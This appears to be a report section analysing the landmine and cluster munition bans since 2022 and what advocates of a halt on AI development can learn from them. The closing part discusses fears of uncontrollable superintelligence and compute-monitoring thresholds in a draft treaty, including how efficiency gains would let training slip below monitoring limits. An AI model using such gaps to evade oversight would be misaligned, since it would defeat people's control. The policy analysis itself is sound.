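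In July 2023 the United States began sending some of its cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Biden administration announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, without giving quantities. The transfers included artillery shells with 72 or 88 submunitions each and ballistic missiles with 300 or 950.

American officials defended the shells with a failure rate, much as British ministers had once defended the M85. They said that fewer than 2.35 per cent of the submunitions were duds, but the test data behind this figure are classified. Older data give 6 to 14 per cent. For 1,000 shells with 72 submunitions each, the difference is considerable:

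- at 2.35 per cent, about 1,700 duds
- at 6 per cent, about 4,300 duds
- at 14 per cent, about 10,100 duds

Even the official rate is more than twice the 1 per cent that the Pentagon had adopted as its policy.

The US Congress did not stop the transfers of cluster munitions. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 15 against an amendment from a Republican and a Democrat that would have cut off all funds for exporting them. Mine exports had been easier to stop in 1993, when no country at war was asking for American mines.

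The Trump administration has moved further away from the convention. In December 2025, the month Hegseth rescinded Biden's landmine policy, the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it. The coalition also sees signs that the United States intends to make cluster munitions at home again.

In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention, would carry out the transfer.

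### Transit through member states

Some of the American shells had already passed through Germany, a member of the convention, although Germany was one of 22 countries whose leaders expressed concern about the American decision to supply them. German journalists reported in July 2024 that the US Army had been sending the shells to Ukraine from its depot at Miesau, in western Germany, since July 2023.

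Members disagree about whether the convention bans the transit of cluster munitions and the storage of foreign stocks. At least 34 members and signatories say it bans both, while seven members, including Britain, Canada and Japan, think it permits both. Germany is in neither group, but it is one of the 38 states that say Article 21, the clause on joint operations, does not excuse help with a prohibited act. Letting an ally ship cluster munitions to a war from one's own territory seems inconsistent with that reading.

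Bulgaria has a weaker case for allowing transit, because it is one of the 34 states that consider it illegal. If a Bulgarian company helps to deliver the Turkish stock, the government will have to stop the company or explain why its interpretation does not apply.

The convention may have had more effect on foreign stockpiles in member states when no ally needed the weapons. Norway and Britain have confirmed that the United States removed its cluster munitions from their territory in 2010, the year the convention took effect.

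### Use since 2022

The evidence that **Russia** has used cluster munitions is overwhelming. Human Rights Watch documented a missile with submunitions hitting the grounds of a hospital in Vuhledar on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia has since used cluster munitions repeatedly in populated areas. The Ukrainian foreign ministry had counted 5,974 cases by June 2025, but this figure comes from a party to the war, and independent researchers cannot reach most of the front to check it.

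**Ukraine** has also used cluster munitions and does not deny it. Its forces reportedly fired cluster rockets at the Russian-held village of Husarivka in March 2022, well before the American deliveries. Reporters later watched Ukrainian gunners fire the American shells. The evidence for attacks inside Russia is weaker. Russian officials and state media made at least 25 allegations of such attacks between August 2024 and July 2025, but the coalition could not verify them.

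The evidence that **Iran** has used cluster munitions became much stronger within a year. In June 2025, only the Israeli military said an Iranian missile had carried submunitions, and the coalition treated this as an allegation. The coalition's 2026 survey lists Iran as a confirmed user that repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel that year.

A researcher for the survey told The National (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026) that his team could not verify any allegations of use by **Israel** in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, or by Israel or the United States in Iran in 2026. Photographs of duds are not enough to prove use. For example, unexploded submunitions appeared in Lebanon after Israeli strikes in 2024, but one still had its ribbon folded. The ribbon unfurls when a submunition falls, so this one had probably never been fired. The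 coalition concluded that Israeli strikes had blown it out of a Hezbollah weapons store.

**Thailand** used cluster munitions in its border conflict with Cambodia. In July 2025, as the fighting began, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported a statement that they were permissible "when necessary to target military objectives". By November, Human Rights Watch's *Alleged cluster munition remnant kills Cambodian boy* (2025) said the Thai authorities had appeared to admit using them between 24 and 28 July, while claiming that the weapons had no lasting effects on civilians. According to the Bangkok Post's *Thailand*, the army has dismissed Cambodian accusations as a distortion of the facts, but its reply that it aims only at military targets does not deny firing the weapons.

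The evidence that Thailand used cluster munitions again in December 2025 relies more heavily on Cambodian officials. Mine Action Review (2026) cites them and a demining charity, and describes shelling in both months with three types of submunition, including the M85, which Britain had tried hard to keep.

Cambodia asked the convention's members to condemn Thailand. AKP's *Cambodia Urges CCM to Condemn Thailand's Use of Cluster Munitions* (2025) reports that a Cambodian minister wrote to the foreign minister of Laos, which was due to chair the next review conference. Neither Cambodia nor Thailand belongs to the convention. In December 2024, Thailand voted for the UN resolution supporting the convention, and Cambodia abstained.

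Members have generally responded by condemning use by anyone. At least 41 states criticised the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the members' meeting of September 2024 condemned all use "by any actor". A working paper for the 2026 review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) repeats this wording, which covers Thailand and Ukraine without naming either. That suits governments arming Ukraine.

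The coalition recorded 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, most of them in Ukraine. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports that this is the third-highest total since the survey began. The 2024 total was 314, but it excluded soldiers. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was known. If the same share applies to the rest, about 925 civilians were killed or injured in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before.

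### The two bans compared

| | Mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Non-members using them, latest survey | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Members using them since 2022 | Ukraine | none confirmed |
| First American transfer to Ukraine | late 2024 | July 2023 |
| Votes against the latest UN resolution counted here | Russia (2024) | Russia, United States (2025) |

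The cluster munition ban has held better among its members than the mine ban has. No member is known to have used, made or supplied cluster munitions since joining, and 42 have destroyed 179 million submunitions. Someone used cluster munitions in Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but researchers could not establish who. This record is less impressive than it looks, because Ukraine, the Mine Ban Treaty member most in need of mines, never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its conduct therefore counts as a violation of the mine treaty but not of the cluster munition convention.

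Among states outside the two treaties, the ban on mines constrained suppliers for longer than the ban on cluster munitions did. One reason is that cluster munitions still have more possible buyers. The convention has 85 states outside it, at least 48 of which hold stocks, while about 35 states remain outside the mine treaty. The artillery war in Ukraine also created a demand for shells that the United States could meet quickly from its depots.

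Sudan has used cluster munitions before, but the coalition knows of no allegation that anybody used them in the recent fighting there. Syria's new government does not appear to have used them since it overthrew Assad in December 2024. The coalition attributes this apparent restraint to the norm against cluster munitions, although military reasons could explain either case.

Most governments that use cluster munitions still offer some defence. Russia argues that the weapons are lawful and do harm only when armies misuse them, as Adam Ingram argued for Britain in 2003. Ukraine says it follows the laws of war. Myanmar told the UN that its munitions "do not fall within the characteristics" of cluster munitions as the convention defines them, although it never accepted the convention. Of all these statements, only Myanmar's denial and Thailand's claim about lasting effects are factual claims that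 an inspector could test on the ground.

Suppliers have become less embarrassed about transferring cluster munitions. When the press reported that Israel, Poland, Romania and Türkiye might have given some to Ukraine, none admitted it and some angrily denied it. In 2021, Türkiye had assured the convention's president that it had not transferred any since 2005 and did not intend to. In 2026, a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 cluster munitions from Türkiye appeared in the Congressional Record.

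## The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty. It gave notice in September 2024 that it was withdrawing from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the ICRC reported in March 2025 that the withdrawal had just taken effect. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing" from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Euronews' *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April, and within a year all five countries had left the treaty.

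| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the five withdrawals as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. None of the five countries had joined the treaty early. Poland signed in December 1997 but took 15 years to ratify.

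Three states joined the treaty in the same period. The Marshall Islands and Tonga became members in 2025, the first new members since 2017, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) on that December's meeting of members. They raised the total from 164 to 166. The five withdrawals cut it to 161, and Lebanon's accession on 1 May 2026 brought it to 162. The treaty also takes about six months to enter into force for new members, so it has bound Lebanon only since 1 November.

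### How a member can leave

Every member has the right to withdraw under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, whose full text is available from UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. A departing government must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but a state "engaged in an armed conflict" at that point stays bound until the conflict ends.

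A government that gives notice in peacetime and is attacked in the fifth month therefore cannot leave the treaty. The article does not distinguish between attackers and victims.

This rule keeps the ban in force when an army most wants to lay mines, which is why the delegates in Oslo refused the American request for a right to leave in wartime. It also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early. In *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian defence think tank, Delval and Rogers (2026) argue that the five left "while they still had the opportunity to do so lawfully". The five had seen what happened to Ukraine, which had waited too long to leave.

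### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but a withdrawal could not take effect while the country was at war. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty from 17 July. The government introduced, adopted and signed the suspension law within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

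Zelensky said he wanted "at least parity" with Russia (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*). The foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

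Ukraine's legal argument for suspending the Mine Ban Treaty rests on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transformed what the treaty requires. As Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out, Ukraine said it had joined the mine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

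Human Rights Watch replies that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict when it accepted a ban that applies "under any circumstances". But Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor who once worked for the ICRC, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. He thinks the invasion can be seen as a fundamental change. However, no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force, and war is a poor reason to suspend a rule that governs conduct in war.

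Human Rights Watch also cites Article 73, under which the Vienna Convention does not decide questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities. If Article 73 applies, Ukraine cannot rely on Article 62. Ukraine could still argue from customary law, which has its own version of the rule on changed circumstances.

Ukraine's other possible arguments are no better. It cannot treat Russia's mine-laying as a breach of the treaty, because Russia never joined. It could argue that the right to withdraw from the treaty includes the right to suspend it, which is a milder step. Kolb answers that a suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it could not begin until the war ended, when Ukraine would no longer need it.

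Article 20 is the most serious obstacle for Ukraine. The negotiators considered whether a member at war should be able to free itself of the ban, and decided that it should stay bound. Ukraine is therefore almost certainly still bound by the ban.

Few members formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, probably because most governments did not want to be seen criticizing a country under invasion. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland sent objections to the UN on 17 October 2025, and Norway and Colombia followed. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and invited Ukraine to keep talking.

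Evidence that Ukraine has used the mines has become much firmer. Its forces reportedly fired mines by rocket into and around Russian-occupied Izium in 2022, and Ukraine said it was investigating. In December 2025 UN News (2025) reported indications of new use, apparently including mines dropped by drones. A year later the campaigners stated in their annual survey that Ukraine was using and producing mines, some of them 3D-printed, according to The National. Ukraine still holds old stocks, which it should have destroyed by 2010. Greece, which is not at war, has also missed its deadline for destroying stocks.

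### The case for leaving

Estonia cited "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war in its notice of withdrawal. Finland said it had assessed its defence needs in a worse security environment (Counter-IED Report). Delval and Rogers give the most detailed version of the military argument behind both statements, which is that mines slow attackers down and steer them into ground that artillery and drones can hit. Mines also wound more often than they kill, so other soldiers have to carry the casualties away.

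The main example is the Surovikin Line, a belt of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields that Russia built across more than 800 kilometres of occupied Ukraine. It did much to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland would be the defenders in a war with Russia, so they could expect the same benefit.

But this example provides little evidence about anti-personnel mines, the weapon the treaty bans. Delval and Rogers acknowledge that their tactical discussion covers landmines in general, and treaty members may lay as many antivehicle mines as they like. To justify leaving, a government would have to show what anti-personnel mines add, such as preventing enemy soldiers from lifting the antivehicle mines by hand.

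Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million anti-personnel mines on its border at the start of the invasion and that they had delayed the Russians considerably. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention to deploy its own production* repeats the claim without a source. Ukraine once had enough mines for this, but using that many would have been an enormous breach of the treaty, and the reports from 2022 of Ukraine using such mines concern Izium. Kluzik-Rostkowska may have been counting antivehicle mines.

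Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) that nobody had presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that antipersonnel mines stopped Russian troops.

The opponents also have little evidence. Norwegian People's Aid's *Frequently asked questions* says anti-personnel mines have "negligible military value" against an invader. It relies on an ICRC study whose conclusions a panel of senior officers confirmed in December 2004, long before small drones changed the battlefield. According to the ICRC, the panel thought armies had other ways to close off ground and to protect antivehicle mines. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025), by two ICRC specialists, argues that newer technology has made the mines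 even less relevant.

Drones could support either side of this argument. A drone can watch and attack the ground a minefield is supposed to close, which may make the mines unnecessary. It can also drop mines in front of an advancing unit, which makes them more flexible. Ukraine makes and lays them even though it loses goodwill among governments it depends on, so its commanders presumably find them useful. That is a reason to doubt the word "negligible", but it doesn't show how much the mines contribute. None of the published arguments separates the effect of anti-personnel mines from that of antivehicle mines, trenches, artillery and drones.

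### One-sided restraint

Supporters of withdrawal also say it is unfair for a defender to observe a ban that the aggressor ignores. iG (2026) quotes Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, as saying that Ukraine could not remain bound while its enemy had no restrictions. The members accepted this risk knowingly, since Russia had refused to join from the start, but most of them did not expect to fight Russia.

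The complaint is strong if anti-personnel mines do a lot to stop an invasion, because the ban is then a real handicap for the victim of an attack. If they do little, a country that gives them up loses little, whatever the enemy does.

The humanitarian case against anti-personnel mines applies whether or not Russia uses them, because mines laid in Finland would be just as dangerous to Finns regardless of what Russia does in Ukraine. The Finnish armed forces have promised accurate maps and detailed plans for removal. The Baltic states intend to lay anti-personnel mines only once fighting has begun, which would avoid accidents in peacetime.

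Both promises would be hard to keep in a war. The ICRC study found that even professional armies rarely marked and mapped their minefields as their doctrine required. Troops who start laying mines after an attack has begun will have less time to record them. Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt adds that the sensors in many modern mines make them harder to remove.

### Fifteen million Polish mines

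Poland has by far the largest plans. It intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and production may start as early as the end of 2026 (Common Dreams (2026)). That number of mines is about five times the American stock and more than half the Russian one. The state-owned company Belma has a contract to make the mines in large quantities.

Poland may also export landmines. In December 2025, when the treaty still bound Poland, the deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said that his country's own needs came first but that Ukraine was "absolutely a priority" (Common Dreams, *Poland to Weaken Global Treaty by Making Landmines for Eastern Border*, 2025). Ukraine is not free to buy the mines, even though Poland may now sell them.

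Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028. Lithuania has announced that it will make and buy mines again, and has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production. Latvia reportedly wants to pay for its mines with EU money. Human Rights Watch lists Latvia and Lithuania among the states that have declared an intention to develop or acquire anti-personnel mines. It does not list Estonia, although the joint Baltic defence plan provides for such mines. The latest survey does not record any of the five withdrawing states as having laid mines.

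The remaining members reacted mildly. At least 22 had voiced concern by December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). At their meeting that month, the treaty's members noted the withdrawals "with regret" and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. All five departing states were still members and took part in the meeting, which may help to explain the wording.

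### Why these five left

All five states that left the treaty share a land border with Russia, a non-member, and their governments gave Russia's war as the reason. Until 2025 the main question about non-members was whether the treaty's members could influence them, but in these withdrawals the influence ran the other way.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to prompt the withdrawals than its use of mines there. A government that fears an invasion wants obstacles whether or not the invader uses mines. Finland's assessment of its defence needs would have been much the same if Russia had attacked Ukraine without laying any. Some of the Polish and Lithuanian defences also face Belarus, which belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty but let Russian forces invade Ukraine from its territory.

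The timing needs further explanation, because the defence ministers recommended withdrawal only three years after the invasion. The failed Ukrainian offensive of 2023 may have changed minds about minefields, and the American deliveries of mines to Ukraine in late 2024 may have made the weapon more acceptable. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the March announcement also followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. A government that doubted this promise would be unlikely to say so in a formal notice to the UN, so the official reasons cannot show how much such doubts mattered.

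The states that withdrew clearly influenced one another. Four of them announced their recommendation to withdraw together, so they shared the criticism, and Finland followed within weeks. But by November 2026 the withdrawals had not spread beyond Russia's neighbours. Moldova and Slovakia, which border Ukraine, are still members. This pattern fits military interest better than a reverse norm cascade, in which governments would have left because others were leaving.

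Norway is the exception among the NATO members that border Russia. It stayed in both treaties and objected to Ukraine's suspension. It had hosted the final negotiations on mines and started those on cluster munitions, so leaving would have damaged its reputation more than it damaged Latvia's. A threat from Russia was apparently necessary for a withdrawal but not sufficient.

### Why the others stayed

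Most of the remaining members have had little reason to leave. All but five of the 162 report that they hold no stocks of anti-personnel mines, so withdrawing would be useful only if they then bought or made some. Even Finland, a rich country with a clear motive, will not begin production until two years after its exit. Few of the remaining members expect a neighbour to invade. The fact that more than 150 states joined and stayed therefore does not show that they would keep to the ban under threat.

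The conduct of members in or near a war is more informative. Neither Cambodia nor Thailand gave notice of withdrawal over their 2025 border conflict. Instead, they took their dispute about new mines to the treaty's compliance committee and the UN Secretary-General. Thailand had an interest in upholding the rule it accused Cambodia of breaking, and Cambodia had an interest in denying the accusation.

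Lebanon joined during a conflict, even though Article 20 prevents it from leaving while it is at war. It must also destroy any stocks by November 2030. Nothing published indicates that the Lebanese army wanted to lay mines, so this may have been an easy promise to make, but Lebanon could have waited until the fighting was over.

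## What advocates of an AI halt can take from these treaties

An AI halt is a proposed stop to the development of AI systems above some level of capability. Most proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed people at nearly every mental task and that its opponents fear nobody could control. Advocates of a halt cite nuclear weapons more often than the landmine and cluster munition bans, even though the bans seem an obvious precedent because governments achieved them without the largest military powers. The campaigners who cite the bans mostly want to prohibit autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

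### Who cites the treaties

Human Rights Watch (2022) urged supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, citing the mine and cluster munition treaties among its models. It argued that major military powers had repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block what most members wanted. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, also recommends an Oslo-style process with a deadline, voting and a role for campaigners. It adds that the norm against cluster munitions has damaged the reputations of those who use them. That claim has been harder to believe since 2023, when the United States began shipping cluster munitions to Ukraine.

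The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a halt, draws on precedents other than these treaties. In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI names nuclear nonproliferation, arms reduction and technology bans as useful precedents, but prefers to compare a halt to a wartime alliance between rivals. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, relies on the nuclear comparison in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

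Des Browne, who withdrew Britain's "dumb" cluster munitions as Defence Secretary in 2007, also signed that call. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. Belgium likewise banned mines and cluster munitions before the treaties did, but Browne compares superintelligence only with nuclear weapons.

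### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

The dispute over autonomous weapons is the closest current test of the Ottawa and Oslo method. The CCW's members set up an expert group on these weapons in 2014. At the December 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International then called for committed states to lead a process outside the CCW, like those on mines and cluster bombs, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) replied that a ban by dozens of countries that did not make the weapons would be of little use. The Clinton administration had made much the same objection to the Ottawa process.

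Support for new rules on autonomous weapons has grown since then. Sixty-eight states wanted a legal instrument in 2021. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is about 84 per cent of the UN's members, almost the same share that voted for the December 1996 resolution urging a binding agreement on mines. But the United States, which introduced the 1996 resolution, opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons.

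The CCW's next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

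The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states were content to keep talking for a 14th year.

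The reports from Geneva mention no government inviting others to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did in 1996 and Norway did in 2006. Canada is unlikely to host such talks, since the *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* describes the country's approach as "studied ambiguity". The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

The case for leaving the CCW is nevertheless at least as good as it was in 2006. The same few states have blocked binding rules for years, and a treaty without them would still restrain its members' armies and leave fewer customers for the weapons. But such a treaty would be harder to enforce than the cluster munition ban, because a drone that attacks on its own may look exactly like one that a soldier controls, whereas an unexploded M85 can be found on the ground. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*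 (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in an attack.

### Superintelligence compared with the banned weapons

| | Mines and cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to those who hold it | low for most owners, high for a few | high for leading armies | nobody has it, but some expect it to be decisive |
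| Producers | more than 50 states have made mines, and 36 have made cluster munitions or reserve the right | several major powers | a few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Detecting a breach | use leaves victims and fragments; secret stocks are hard to find | hard, because software makes the difference | large data centres are visible; their use and research are not |
| Victims before a ban | tens of thousands of amputees in Cambodia alone | few confirmed cases | none |
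| One major power stays out | members' people still benefit | members' restraint still has some value | the ban may fail completely |

A halt would require giving up far more than the American moratorium on mine exports did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and hurt financial markets. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while building a model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Companies could keep using such models but could not train another on that scale.

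*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* adds that AI also has civilian uses, such as programming and drug discovery, so a pause becomes more painful as more of the economy depends on AI. In one respect a halt would require less than the mine ban did, because no army has a superintelligence to destroy. But governments and companies that expect superintelligence to bring them lasting dominance will value it more than Belgium valued its old mines.

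Advanced AI has few producers, which makes a halt easier to organise and check but makes the Ottawa method less useful. Many of the governments that signed the Mine Ban Treaty had mines to destroy, whereas 150 governments without an advanced AI industry could ban superintelligence without stopping any projects.

**Detection.** An army can hide mines in any shed, but training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Miotti points out that the largest data centres use as much power as a small city and show up on satellite images. A satellite cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, so the MIRI draft puts inspectors in the buildings. It allows unmonitored clusters only up to the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take:

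- about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins
- about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins

These limits would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the monitoring threshold. The 16 chips could train it in three days. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, but inspectors would find a researcher's ideas much harder to check than a data centre. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) instead proposes lowering the thresholds as methods improve.

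Parliaments took up the issue of landmines because people had lost legs to them. Advocates of an AI halt cannot point to such victims, since superintelligence has injured nobody. The sceptical essay on a pause argues that the danger cannot easily be demonstrated until it is too late.

The CCW's members preemptively banned blinding lasers in 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents this as a model for autonomous weapons, and Scher and colleagues cite it for superintelligence. They also note that the protocol forbids using and transferring the lasers, but not building or testing them. An AI halt would have to prevent superintelligence from being built. The lasers were also a minor weapon, and since the CCW decides by consensus, the ban passed only because no member wanted them enough to object.

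### One developer outside the treaty

A mine ban prevents more injuries with each country that complies. Suppose armies in 100 countries each lay mines that injure 100 people a year. If 90 of those countries join a ban and keep to it, 9,000 of the 10,000 injuries stop, whatever the other ten do.

A halt meant to prevent a global catastrophe works differently. Suppose that five developers are trying to build superintelligence and that each has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are only illustrative:

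| Chance for each developer | Risk if all five continue | Risk if four stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 90 per cent | more than 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent |

In the first row, a partial halt removes most of the danger. But the developers that agree to stop are likely to be the careful ones, so the one that continues may be more dangerous than average. The second row is closer to MIRI's view that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. In that row, the one remaining developer is nearly as dangerous as all five together.

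The main benefit of a partial halt would be extra time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They think making superintelligence safe could take decades.

The five exits from the Mine Ban Treaty show that its members also worry about what a neighbour outside it might do. But one country's exit from an AI halt could end the protection for everyone, whereas Finland's exit from the treaty did not make a field in Mozambique more dangerous.

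For this reason the MIRI draft departs from the main procedural lesson of the Ottawa process, whose 1997 negotiations in Oslo gave no state a veto. The draft's governing council would start with the United States and China and decide by consensus, so each could block the other. An annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15 that decides most questions by majority. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders. Both designs have drawbacks, but a veto is easier to defend when the agreement would be worthless without the states that demand one.

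The annotated draft is also much harsher on non-members than the Mine Ban Treaty is. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty encourage other states to join. Under the draft, members could respond to a dangerous AI project with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, even in a country that had never joined. If that country had nuclear weapons, enforcing the halt could cause a disaster.

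Advocates answer that the same danger gives every state a reason to join. PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that once a government recognises uncontrollable AI as a threat, foreign projects become a problem for its own security. The point is sound, and mines posed no comparable problem, since Belgium lost very little if India kept its stocks. But the argument works only if leaders share the campaigners' view of the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

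The objection that China would race ahead is also less certain than it sounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be the hardest state to bring into an AI halt, as it was for the mine ban.

### Control of chips

A coalition might be able to hold back an outsider by cutting off its supplies. Miotti describes three bottlenecks in the chip industry: Nvidia in the United States designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls such control of computing power a "pause button". The mine treaty had no equivalent, because a country or an armed group can make a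 simple mine without imported parts.

A coalition of middle-sized powers could in theory begin without the United States if it included the Netherlands. It could slow the supply of new chips, but it could not switch off the chips already in American and Chinese data centres.

The countries likely to lead have not chosen this course either. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa where experts wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to agree on safety rules, which is much less than a halt. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the Canadian government published a strategy in June 2026 for building more AI of its own and relying less on American companies.

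In the same month, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the most capable models of Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. This is some evidence that a major power can stop a leading product at home very quickly. But the order did not stop anyone from training new models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic also noted that the weakness that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

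### Companies and investors

Stigma might influence AI developers even where the law does not bind them, as investors' questions helped lead Singapore's only manufacturer of cluster munitions to stop making them. But the comparison is weak, because Textron gave up a product with few remaining buyers, while AI companies are selling something their customers want. A pension fund can refuse to buy shares in a bomb manufacturer, but would find it harder to separate a company's work on superintelligence from its ordinary software.

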